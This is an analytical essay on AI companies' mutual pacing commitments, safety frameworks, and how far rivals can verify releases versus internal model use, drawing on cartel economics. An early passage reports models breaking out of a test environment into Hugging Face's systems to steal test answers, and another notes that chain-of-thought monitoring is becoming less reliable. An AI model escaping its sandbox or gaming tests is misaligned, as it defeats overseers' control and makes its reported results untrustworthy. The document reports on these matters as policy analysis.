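# Public model releases as self-enforcing commitments, and the unseen use of AI models inside companies

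## AI companies' promises to one another and the life of a model

A few companies build the most capable AI models, which the industry calls frontier models. In the United States they are chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (through its laboratory Google DeepMind), Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. These companies compete hard for customers, researchers and investors. They also promise to hold a model back until it passes certain tests, to offer it only to selected customers, to keep its inner workings secret, or to slow AI development as a whole. Most such promises used to concern the public or a government. In 2026 company leaders began to talk about promises that would also bind their rivals. A company that restrains itself on that basis will want to know whether the others are doing the same. How much it can find out depends on which stage of a model's life the promise covers.

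### From training run to published weights

A model begins as an enormous set of numbers, called weights, which a training run repeatedly adjusts on thousands of computer chips. In the essay *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes AI as "grown more than designed" and admits that the results of large training runs sometimes surprise the people running them (Pachocki, 2026). At this stage, only the developer's staff can see the model. A competitor may know that a company owns a large data centre without knowing what it is training there.

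Developers start testing a model before its training ends. They check whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, break into computer systems or automate AI research, and they typically repeat the checks before and after release. Outside evaluators sometimes take part. Everyone else learns the results when the developer publishes them, usually in a document called a system card that is released with the model.

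Some models are never released. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released. OpenAI described the other, more capable model as an "internal-only research prototype" that it had never meant to release, as Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. If the prototype had stayed inside its test environment, outsiders might never have heard of it. Hugging Face had detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it with its own testing.

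When a model performs well, the company's employees start using it, as do its AI agents, programs in which a model carries out long tasks such as writing and running code with little supervision. This internal deployment can begin well before any customer sees the model and continue long after. Anthropic has said that its model Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's systems. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* compares that figure with low single digits before early 2025. Outsiders know the figure because Anthropic disclosed it. Similarly, less than a week after releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI revealed that a stronger, unreleased model had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.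 Rivals learned from the announcement that the model existed, but not how long OpenAI had been using it or for what.

Companies often give selected partners access next. Nolan reports that OpenAI had to postpone full availability of GPT-5.6 and divide access into tiers because US officials judged its capabilities similar to those of Anthropic models they had already restricted. Partners know what they have access to, and when there are enough of them the news tends to spread, but a rival without access still can't run its own tests.

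When a company releases a model to any paying or registered customer, a competitor's engineers can use it the same day. Competitors can see a withdrawal just as easily because customers lose access, as they did when Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls.

For some models, the developer takes one more step and publishes the weights. Anyone can then download the model, run it on their own machines and modify it, and the developer has no practical way to take it back. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, argues that most such open models compete on cost, control and speed of response rather than at the frontier (Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). The developers of the strongest American models mostly guard their weights as trade secrets.

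### The kinds of promise

The simplest kind of promise is a company's public statement about what it will do. Lehane wrote in September 2026 that where safety risks are unacceptable, OpenAI will "slow or stop the development or deployment of systems we cannot sufficiently safeguard". This requires nothing of anyone else, and OpenAI judges which risks are unacceptable. The same month, Anthropic's chief executive made a more concrete commitment to give outside evaluators continuing access to the company, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents (Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this a "great idea" and said that OpenAI would do the same (ABC News (2026), *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*). Anthropic had evaluators at work by November.

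A safety framework is a more detailed commitment, a published policy in which a company names levels of dangerous capability and commits to particular safeguards when a model reaches them. The most systematic comparison is *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, an organisation that tests frontier models. It found twelve companies with such policies in December 2025. Nine set out conditions for halting a deployment, and eight did so for halting development. The difference matters to outsiders because customers notice when an expected product isn't released, but not when a training run is halted.

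Under OpenAI's framework, the company may not release a model with "High" capability until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. A model with "Critical" capability needs safeguards even during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. After the Hugging Face break-in, several outside experts told Fortune that the episode might have reached "Critical", the level at which OpenAI has pledged to pause development until it has better controls. OpenAI did not confirm whether it had, but Altman said that the incident had forced the company to pause training. People outside OpenAI therefore could not establish whether the framework required a pause, and they could learn only from Altman whether one took place.

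At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. It is easy to check whether a company has published a framework, but publication doesn't show that the company follows it. On September 29, 2026, executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Signatories are to set up four layers of control: internal monitoring of models' capabilities and behavior, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent external auditor, and an independent committee of the board. As Mascellino (2026) describes them in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, none of these layers limits how fast a company may develop AI or when it may release it. Mascellino also explains that the accord is voluntary and adds no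 regulatory requirement. Trump called it "morally binding". Dario Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

Calls for AI companies to agree to slow down multiplied through 2026. In June, Anthropic raised the idea of a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI development, which would need the leading laboratories to take part and a credible way for them to show compliance. On September 3, the sponsors of frontier AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California asked the companies to negotiate, without waiting for governments, a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that third parties could verify (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026), in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*).

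On September 12, Amodei published his essay, which proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law prevents this. Governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian states. Within nine hours, Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, had all endorsed the essay's direction. Berkowitz (2026) observed in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that they had not settled what "slow" would mean. In his November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI infeasible and undesirable, and outlines legislation that would include limits on how fast AI systems can improve themselves.

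These proposals share the word "pacing", which AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses to mean moderating when AIs above a given level of capability "are developed" within a jurisdiction. Under that definition, a company could postpone every release for a year and still break a pacing agreement if its researchers kept building stronger models in the meantime.

### "Pacing the Frontier" and "An Alien Mind"

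The word "pacing" caught on through *Pacing the Frontier*, a short statement that employees of the leading AI companies published on July 28, 2026. It argues that these companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that society may need the option to buy time. It adds that each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". The statement asks only that the US government support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing "the frontier of automated AI development".

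The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Fortune that they didn't want a pause. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, thought the wording was far too soft. The mild wording probably helped attract signatures, since people could sign without believing it was time to slow down.

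The list of signatories passed 1,200 within about a day. It included Amodei and several other Anthropic co-founders, Pachocki and OpenAI's chief research officer Mark Chen, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape its language. Musk's company was conspicuously absent. Most staff had not signed when Andrew Trask made an early count, which *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), reprints. Trask put the share who had signed at 9.8 percent for Anthropic, 3.3 percent for OpenAI and 1.9 percent for Google DeepMind. These percentages are rough because the headcounts came from LinkedIn.

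A few signatories asked for more than the text did. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted laboratories to start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wanted to begin with more openness at home about training, internal deployment and the pace of progress, arguing that democratic decisions are impossible without that information.

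Pachocki's essay followed on September 6. He expects progress to continue at its current speed into recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems increasingly design and train their own successors, and he thinks nobody is ready for it. He is worried partly because OpenAI's tests show that its main method for checking whether a model behaves as intended is becoming less reliable. That method is to read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out on the way to an answer. He believes no laboratory has solved alignment (getting AI to try to do the right thing by human standards) or monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

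His proposals go further than the July statement. He writes that OpenAI will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". He says the companies' own safety frameworks should become "widely mandated safety bars for continued development", which third-party auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. Until such bars exist, he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common, and he wants governments to make international coordination a top priority. He sees defence as the strongest argument for continuing quickly, since protecting against dangerous AI may take powerful, well-aligned AI.

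Midway through the essay, Pachocki says that OpenAI directs its research towards self-improvement because it believes this is the only way to stay at the frontier. Awkwardly, he then says he does not think the research community should collectively choose to greatly accelerate such research, especially in the short term.

### Why companies say they cannot slow down alone

The two statements are compatible, and the usual explanation is the prisoner's dilemma, a puzzle from game theory that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applied to the industry that summer. In the simplest case, two laboratories can each slow down or race. If both slow down, both gain time to make their systems safe and neither loses ground to the other. But racing looks better to each laboratory whatever it expects its rival to do. If the rival slows down, racing wins it the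 lead, and if the rival races, slowing down would lose it customers, staff and influence while the danger from the rival's models remained. Both therefore race, and both end up worse off than if they had slowed down.

The same reasoning applies between countries. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the United States couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". Amodei accepts a version of this, arguing that democracies can slow down only as much as their lead over China allows.

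How well the story fits is open to dispute. Companies do sometimes slow down alone, as OpenAI did when it paused some of its work after the Hugging Face incident. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government, and said that refusing would show their appeals were an attempt to capture the regulators. Altman said that OpenAI needed neither legislation nor an exemption from antitrust law to start addressing safety. Amodei has long held that restraint can benefit a company, because good practices attract recruits and customers and competitors then copy them. These are fair objections to the idea that a company can do nothing by itself, but weaker objections to the claim that it can't hold back for long, at real commercial cost, while others press ahead.

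One way out of the dilemma is a conditional promise, in which each company slows down provided that the others do. A company can sensibly keep such a promise only if it can tell what the others are doing, so the laboratories want a neutral body that can verify a slowdown, experts told Fortune. No such body yet covers the whole industry. Without a court or regulator behind it, a promise has to enforce itself, meaning that others would notice a breach and the company would lose more than it gained by it. Some breaches are much easier to notice than others. If a company promises not to put a model on general sale before March, its competitors can see whether the model is on sale. But to check that the company isn't using the model in the meantime to build the next one, they would need to see the daily work of its researchers and their agents.

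## When a promise enforces itself

Much of ordinary business rests on promises that nobody would take to court. *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (Telser, 1980) defines such agreements in a way that fits AI companies well. Each party keeps deciding for itself whether to continue or stop. It stops if, and only if, the immediate gain from stopping exceeds the present value, or worth today, of what it expects to gain by continuing. No outsider decides whether a party has broken the agreement, sets damages or imposes a penalty.

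This definition doesn't depend on good faith. Telser's later chapter of the same name opens with Machiavelli's advice that a prudent ruler should break his word when keeping it would harm him and his reasons for giving it no longer apply. An AI company that sincerely wants to slow down may keep a promise even when doing so hurts it. But its rivals, who have to decide how far to slow down themselves, can't tell whether it is sincere. They will want to know whether it would keep the promise even if it followed Machiavelli's advice.

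Telser presents the theory as a solution to the prisoner's dilemma. When two laboratories choose only once whether to race, both race. If they face the same choice every month, and each can see what the other did last month, a laboratory that races will cause the other to stop holding back. A laboratory that cares enough about the later months will therefore hold back too, but only if the other would find out that it had raced.

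### Secret price cuts

The classic study of that problem, Stigler's *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964), is about cartels, groups of sellers who agree to keep prices high. Any member would earn more by secretly undercutting the rest, and an American cartel can't sue a member who cheats because the agreement itself is illegal. Stigler argues that enforcing such an agreement is basically a matter of detecting cheating. Once the other sellers discover a price cut, they match it, and the advantage disappears. He finds that secret price cuts brought down many cartels, though he warns that successful conspiracies are less likely to come to light.

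He also works out how quickly secrecy breaks down as more people learn of it. If a rival has a chance p of hearing about any one discount, a seller who gives the discount to n customers has a chance of 1 − (1 − p)^n of being found out. Even if p is 1 percent, that chance is about 63 percent with 100 customers and almost 100 percent with 1,000. Stigler remarks that nobody has yet invented a way to advertise a price cut to numerous customers without any rival noticing. He therefore expects cartels to hold in sales to many small buyers and to fail in sales to a few large ones. The best buyer for a cartel is a government that opens sealed bids in public and reads out each bidder's price.

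Releasing a model to the public is much like bidding in public. Using an unreleased model for the company's own research is more like giving a discount to a single customer, except that the customer is the company itself.

Sellers who can't see each other's prices look for indirect evidence of secret price cuts. A cut is worth making only if it wins business, so effective cheating shows up as customers switching sellers. The more customers a seller has, the easier it is to tell cheating from chance. In Stigler's calculations for two sellers whose customers return 95 percent of the time, a cheating seller can add about 7 percent to its sales without arousing suspicion when there are 20 buyers, but only 1.5 percent when there are 400. An AI company that secretly uses a model in its research also benefits, but the gain may not reach the market for months, and then it looks like any other product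 improvement. Rivals also have few cases to compare, since each company releases only a handful of major models a year.

According to Stigler, a cartel that detects cheating only slowly and incompletely has to keep prices close to the competitive level, so that cheating isn't very tempting, or limit its agreement to areas it can police. The same advice applies to AI companies in that position, which can promise one another small sacrifices or make bigger promises about conduct they can see. Inspection might let those bigger promises cover more conduct, although Stigler was cautious about it. Some cartels inspected their members' accounts and still got only limited assurance.

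### What a rival sees and what a court could establish

A rival needs less proof than a court does, because it is only deciding its own conduct and can act on suspicion. In Stigler's model, a seller suspects a competitor when it loses customers in a pattern that would arise by chance about one time in ten. A court would require stronger evidence before awarding damages, as well as a promise whose wording settles what counts as a breach.

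Many promises AI companies make are not worded that way. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's safety framework, several commitments depend on whether a developer can make a "strong argument" that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic concedes in the policy that developers may have very different views of what good risk assessment is. A competitor's safety researchers can read the published argument and form an opinion of it, but a judge would struggle to say at what point it stopped being strong.

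Unlike competitors, courts can order a company to hand over documents. Anthropic plans to keep logs of all its critical AI development work and have AI search them for security threats and worrying behavior, and a court could demand those logs in a lawsuit. Rivals can therefore easily see some breaches that would be hopeless to litigate, while other breaches would be easy to prove in court if anyone outside the company knew enough to sue.

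A self-enforcing promise depends on whether rivals can see it being kept. MacLeod and Malcomson (1989) study the same situation between a firm and an employee who rely partly on an unwritten understanding. They model the job as a repeated game and point out that the understanding works only if each side knows the other is keeping to it. They also examine how written and unwritten terms can work together. AI companies could similarly sign a contract that requires them to publish certain facts, and rely on mutual observation to enforce restraint.

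A promise needs clear wording even without a court, because the parties have to agree about what they have seen. It therefore has to be checkable as well as observable. Suppose one company believes a competitor has broken a promise and responds by dropping its own. If a third company thinks there was no breach, it will see the response as the first violation.

### How soon and how likely discovery must be

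A little algebra shows how much observation a promise needs. Suppose a company that breaks its promise earns an extra g a month until the others find out. They then stop cooperating, which leaves the company permanently worse off by l a month than if everyone had kept their promises. Let d be the monthly discount factor, so the company values a dollar next month at d dollars today.

Take first the case in which discovery always takes k months. The extra income over those months is worth g(1 − d^k)/(1 − d) today. The losses that follow are worth l·d^k/(1 − d). The company does best to keep its promise if the losses are at least as large as the gains. Both sides contain 1 − d, which cancels out, and rearranging the rest gives

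d^k ≥ g/(g + l)

Discovery may instead be a matter of luck, with the same chance q every month. Consider a company deciding whether to cheat for one month more. It gains g now. With probability q, the others find out and it loses l a month from next month onward, which is worth d·l/(1 − d) today. Cheating doesn't pay if the gain is no larger than q times that loss, or

q ≥ g(1 − d)/(d·l)

In *Information Exchange, Market Transparency and Dynamic Oligopoly*, Overgaard and Møllgaard (2005) derive equivalent conditions for cartels. They call the gain from cheating "temptation" and the loss afterwards "deterrence".

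Suppose, for illustration, that the gain is 3 a month, the later loss is 2 a month and the discount factor is 0.95. Then g/(g + l) is 0.6. Since 0.95 to the ninth power is 0.63 and to the tenth just under 0.6, the promise holds if discovery takes nine months or less. If discovery is random, the monthly chance must be at least about 8 percent, or 63 percent over a year. The monthly loss can be smaller than the monthly gain and still deter because it continues forever.

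The table varies the loss and the discount factor and keeps the gain at 3.

| Monthly loss after discovery | Discount factor | Longest lag at which the promise holds | Lowest monthly chance of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.99 | 50 months | 1.5% |
| 2 | 0.95 | 9 months | 8% |
| 2 | 0.90 | 4 months | 17% |
| 0.2 | 0.95 | 1 month | 79% |

Patience matters a great deal. A company with a discount factor of 0.95 a month values a dollar a year from now at only 54 cents. The discount factor also has to allow for the chance that the race ends. If a company's leaders think somebody may win for good within a year or two, they will give little weight to a punishment that would come after that. The companies that most expect AI to transform the world soon may therefore be the hardest to bind.

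The last row of the table shows what happens if a secret lead weakens retaliation. A cartel member who cheats for six months makes some extra money, but its competitors can still match its prices. A laboratory that has spent six months using an unreleased model to build a better one may be so far ahead when the others find out that nothing they do hurts it much. If the loss from retaliation falls from 2 to 0.2 a month, the monthly chance of discovery needed to deter cheating rises from about 8 percent to about 79 percent. If the loss is below about 0.16 a month, even certain discovery within a month would not deter cheating. A detection lag can therefore weaken deterrence both by lengthening the time in which the cheater benefits and by shrinking the penalty.

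The model is crude because it treats the monthly gain as constant, when the gain from automated research could grow as each model helps to build the next. A promise that meets the conditions may also still fail. As Overgaard and Møllgaard explain, repeated games of this kind usually have many possible outcomes, and if every company expects the others to race, racing is as self-enforcing as restraint. Companies have to talk about their intentions to settle on restraint, and they then need information about what the others have actually done if it is to last. The public exchanges between AI executives in September 2026 were almost entirely about intentions.

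Overgaard and Møllgaard wrote their analysis for antitrust authorities, who want cartels to fail. They conclude that competition benefits when firms are slow to learn what their rivals are doing. Companies that wanted a safety agreement to last would need the same openness about each other's conduct that makes those authorities suspicious.

### False alarms

In practice, companies would often have to judge from ambiguous signs whether a promise had been broken, a problem the discussion so far has left out. Carlton and Peltzman (2010), in *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly*, compare judging such signs to playing dice with someone who may be using an unfair die. If you would expect to lose 15 rounds out of 50 with a fair die, losing 20 may just be bad luck, but losing 400 out of 1,000, when you would expect to lose 300, is reason to leave the game.

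Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, show what this does to an agreement. The firms in their model can't see how much the others produce. They see only the market price, which falls when a firm secretly produces too much but also when demand is weak. If the price drops below a certain level, they all compete hard for a while and then go back to cooperating. Nobody in the model cheats, but price wars still happen whenever demand is weak enough, because cheating would be profitable if a low price had no consequences. Green and Porter contrast this with Stigler, whom they read as picturing the cartel as a "policeman" who occasionally has to punish real offences.

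AI companies would have the same trouble explaining a competitor's unexpectedly strong model. The competitor might have broken a promise not to automate its research, or it might have had a good idea or bought more chips. Rivals that retaliate whenever someone pulls ahead will sometimes punish good research, but if they wait until they are certain, real breaches may go unpunished for a long time.

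False alarms also make honest behavior less rewarding. In the example with a loss of 2 and a discount factor of 0.95, suppose a company that keeps its promise still has a 2 percent chance each month of setting off permanent retaliation. For the promise to hold, a company that breaks it must then face a total monthly chance of retaliation of about 13 percent, rather than 8, because an honest company expects to lose the others' cooperation eventually and so has less to lose by cheating. Shorter punishments limit the harm from mistakes but deter less. If rivals forgave a breach after a year, and there were no false alarms, the required chance of discovery would be about 17 percent.

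### What the companies say they will do about rivals

The most obvious way for an AI company to retaliate is to stop doing what it promised. It can release a model that it was holding back, resume a training run or loosen its safeguards. Releasing a finished model takes little time, but catching up with a competitor's research may take many months. A company can only retaliate this way if it has been holding something back, so it can't if everyone is already racing as fast as they can.

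Safety frameworks contain the closest thing to written terms for such responses. They began as if-then commitments in which the "if" was the capability of the company's own model. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. That commitment did not depend on what other companies did. The kind of conditional commitment that matters for pacing adds a second "if", about how rivals act.

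Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. The policy now separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following unilaterally. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", though it adds that this has not happened yet. The change may be smaller than it looks. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic employee, points out that the policy had always allowed for revision if other developers made no similar commitments, although readers could easily think the company had bound itself irrevocably.

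The current version, in force since July 8, 2026, contains three commitments that depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
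- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument, it will delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.
- If it has strong evidence that a competitor has found a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, though without necessarily delaying anything.

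"Highly capable" here refers either to models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or to a doubling of the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automated research. To know whether a competitor will soon reach that point, Anthropic would have to know how far the competitor has automated its own laboratory. Anthropic admits that it often "will not have enough information to determine that the relevant scenario applies" and will then have to use its best judgment.

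By contrast, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to lower its safeguards if another developer creates or releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI's April 2025 announcement mentioned only a rival that "releases" such a system, which is the case OpenAI would find easiest to confirm. The clause drew immediate criticism, Fortune (2025) reported. It may change, since OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the framework in classifying the company's Astra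 model as "Critical" for cybersecurity.

Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), competitors' conduct can affect how Google assesses risk. For models that people could misuse, Google considers what other publicly available models can do and how well their developers protect them. If similar models are already out with few safeguards, it reasons, releasing one more probably adds little risk. Google may also accept security for a model's weights that matches what other developers apply to similar models. It isn't threatening anyone, and the clause doesn't require it to announce when a competitor's conduct has tipped a decision. The review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the framework more generally for relying on internal judgment with little outside accountability.

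Secrecy affects these clauses in opposite ways. If OpenAI can't find out what a rival is doing, it can't confirm that the rival has lower safeguards, so it can't lower its own. If Anthropic can't find out, it lacks the evidence that would trigger its commitments to delay, so it is free to continue. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, but that leaves the decision to Anthropic. Google's comparison with public models needs no inside information, because anyone can test those models.

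All three clauses are weak deterrents. A developer thinking of cutting corners on safety has little to fear if OpenAI would still be more careful than it is, or if Google's risk estimate would change only slightly. Anthropic's terms reward competitors for good safety work more than they punish bad work. The companies did not write these clauses to enforce an agreement with each other. A pacing agreement would need stronger ones, probably a plain statement that each company will resume at full speed if another does.

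### If nobody can hit back

A sceptic could accept all of this and still object that a visible breach may go unpunished. Rivals may notice it but be too far behind to respond. They may also be unwilling, since dropping their own safeguards to punish the breach would endanger the public, and their staff would object.

The doubt about whether rivals would be willing to retaliate can be partly answered. In the standard model, retaliation requires no spite or self-sacrifice, because the retaliating firm goes back to what serves it best when it can't count on the others. Companies that held back only because their competitors did would have good reason to stop. The doubt about whether rivals would be able to retaliate effectively is harder to answer. A rival that is far behind can abandon its restraint completely without hurting the leader much, as the fall in the loss from 2 to 0.2 showed.

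Other people can respond, however. Customers can switch suppliers, employees can quit or speak out, investors can demand changes, and politicians can lose patience with voluntary promises. Milgrom, North and Weingast, who study how merchants kept one another honest, observe that reputation can secure good behavior where there are enough traders and enough trades. A frontier laboratory has few rivals, but it has many customers and hires constantly. The three also ask why commerce needed formal institutions if reputation works so well. One reason is that news of bad behavior has to reach the people who might trade with you next.

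Customers care mainly about the product, and a company that broke a promise about internal research might well have a better product to sell. Employees seem a more serious threat, partly because they are also the most likely to know about a breach. Anthropic lets its staff report breaches of its policy anonymously, and promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. It shares its unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees. By Stigler's arithmetic, if each of 200 people had a one in a thousand chance every month of exposing a breach, the combined chance would be about 18 percent a month. That assumes they decide independently, which colleagues who work for the same company and own shares in it may not do.

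If a regulator decides whether a company has broken its promise and fines it for doing so, the promise is no longer self-enforcing in Telser's sense, although it may work better. Governments can also help without judging individual promises. For pacing, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes combining collective action by the laboratories with government measures that shift incentives and make monitoring easier. Shifting incentives would reduce g or raise l, and better monitoring would raise q.

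A larger loss can make up for a low chance of discovery, but it has to be much larger. If rivals, customers or staff had a 1 percent chance each month of learning about a breach that earned 3 a month, the loss after discovery would have to be about 16 a month, forever, to deter it. Angry customers, departing researchers and a hostile legislature might together cost a company that much, if they believed the accusation.

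## Release dates, staged access and published weights: what outsiders can check

Promises about releases are much more likely to be self-enforcing than promises about internal use, because customers, journalists and competitors are all watching for the release. Disagreements are mostly about the wording: which model the promise covers, what counts as releasing it, who may use it early, and what else the company promised to do by launch day.

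### The launch date

A launch comes with an announcement, a price and a new entry in the list of models developers can choose. People outside the company post test results within hours. When rivals discover a launch in a day rather than nine months, even a small but lasting loss outweighs what the company can earn before they respond. The main exception is a company that expects to keep the customers it wins by being first.

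Outsiders can't see a company's original plans, so if it says it has held a model back for three months, they can't tell whether the model would have been ready sooner. A promise not to release a model before March 1 is therefore much easier to check than a promise to release it three months later than planned, though the company may give up nothing if the model wouldn't have been ready by March anyway. In *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, Belfield (2025) says that developers may treat even the dates of a training run as commercially sensitive, because competitors could use them to predict a release and try to beat it. He suggests that companies publish their expected training dates or give them to a government, which he thinks should not raise the competition concerns that a private exchange among a few rivals would.

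The promise also has to identify a model, and a name does not do this reliably. On February 12, 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for hard problems. The new version scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 percent. Google's safety framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings meaningful new capabilities, so the Midas Project, a watchdog for such policies, asked whether Google had published any. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, by the group's Gallagher, recounts that a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. Google later said that it had also run further evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch.

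A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card (Google's name for a system card). Google's announcement, *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, described the model as the "upgraded core intelligence" behind Deep Think's recent results. Gallagher infers that the public had been using an unannounced frontier model for seven days. The programmer Simon Willison, who reviews new models on his blog, drew much the same conclusion, but only after reading the announcement. Competitors could see the jump in performance on the first day, but not whether it came from a new model or from a better way of running the old one.

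Companies could avoid arguments about names by using test scores to define which models a promise covers. The promise would also have to fix how much computing a model may use for each answer, because scores depend partly on that amount. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1 percent on ARC-AGI-2, well below Deep Think, although Google says the same core powers both.

Public leaderboards can make it unclear whether a model has been released. On Chatbot Arena, the best known, visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Developers sometimes use it to test models they haven't announced. In May 2024 a strong model appeared there under the name "im-also-a-good-gpt2-chatbot". Many visitors guessed that it came from OpenAI, and about a week later OpenAI launched GPT-4o and confirmed that the model had been a version of it. Thousands of people had been able to type questions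 to GPT-4o before its launch, but none of them could choose it, pay for it or build a product on it. Some people would call that a release and others would call it a test. A promise that prohibited any public access would settle the question, and competitors could then watch the leaderboards for strong new models.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the "experimental" label

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, as an "experimental" model that anyone could use for free. Competitors could easily find and test it. It soon led Chatbot Arena with a rating of 1437, against 1406 for OpenAI's best entry, according to *Google Unveils Gemini 2.5*. Google had not published a safety report by then.

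At the White House in July 2023, Google agreed to publish a report on every major public release more powerful than the existing state of the art, covering safety evaluations, limitations and the results of adversarial testing. It made similar promises under a G7 code of conduct that October and at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, found that the model almost certainly fell within the White House commitment.

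People noticed the gap after about a week. By April 2, Google had told Fortune that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The next day, its head of product for Gemini gave TechCrunch a different explanation, that there was no model card because Google considered the release experimental. *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline of the affair by the campaign group PauseAI, includes this explanation.

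Google published a six-page model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after launching the model. It called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate". By then it was describing the model as a "preview" and promising a fuller technical report with the final version, as part of a plan to publish one such report for each family of models. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after its release* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) quotes Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, who called the card "meager". Bankston thought the lack of test results might mean that Google had not finished its safety testing before the release, or that it now published results only once a model was available to all users, but nobody outside Google could tell which explanation was right.

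In July, a member of the British Parliament asked the government for its assessment of Google's compliance with the Seoul commitments. The minister, Feryal Clark, answered that the government expected all signatories to stand by them, according to Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025). In August, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of a "breach of trust" in an open letter organised and published by PauseAI (2025). They argued that calling a model experimental does not release a company from its safety obligations when anyone can use it. Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, had checked its models. It told TIME that the institute had received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the release, which outsiders could not have discovered for themselves.

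Google's defence was weak on the main point, since a model that anyone can use for free is public whatever its label, but it was stronger on timing. As Nolan and Kahn quote them, the commitments set no deadline for a report, and the Seoul text lets companies withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. The lawmakers seem to have understood this. Nolan (2025) reports in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* that they asked Google to define deployment as the point at which the public can use a model, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name its outside testers and say when they had tested. With those changes, a journalist could check whether Google had published its reports on time.

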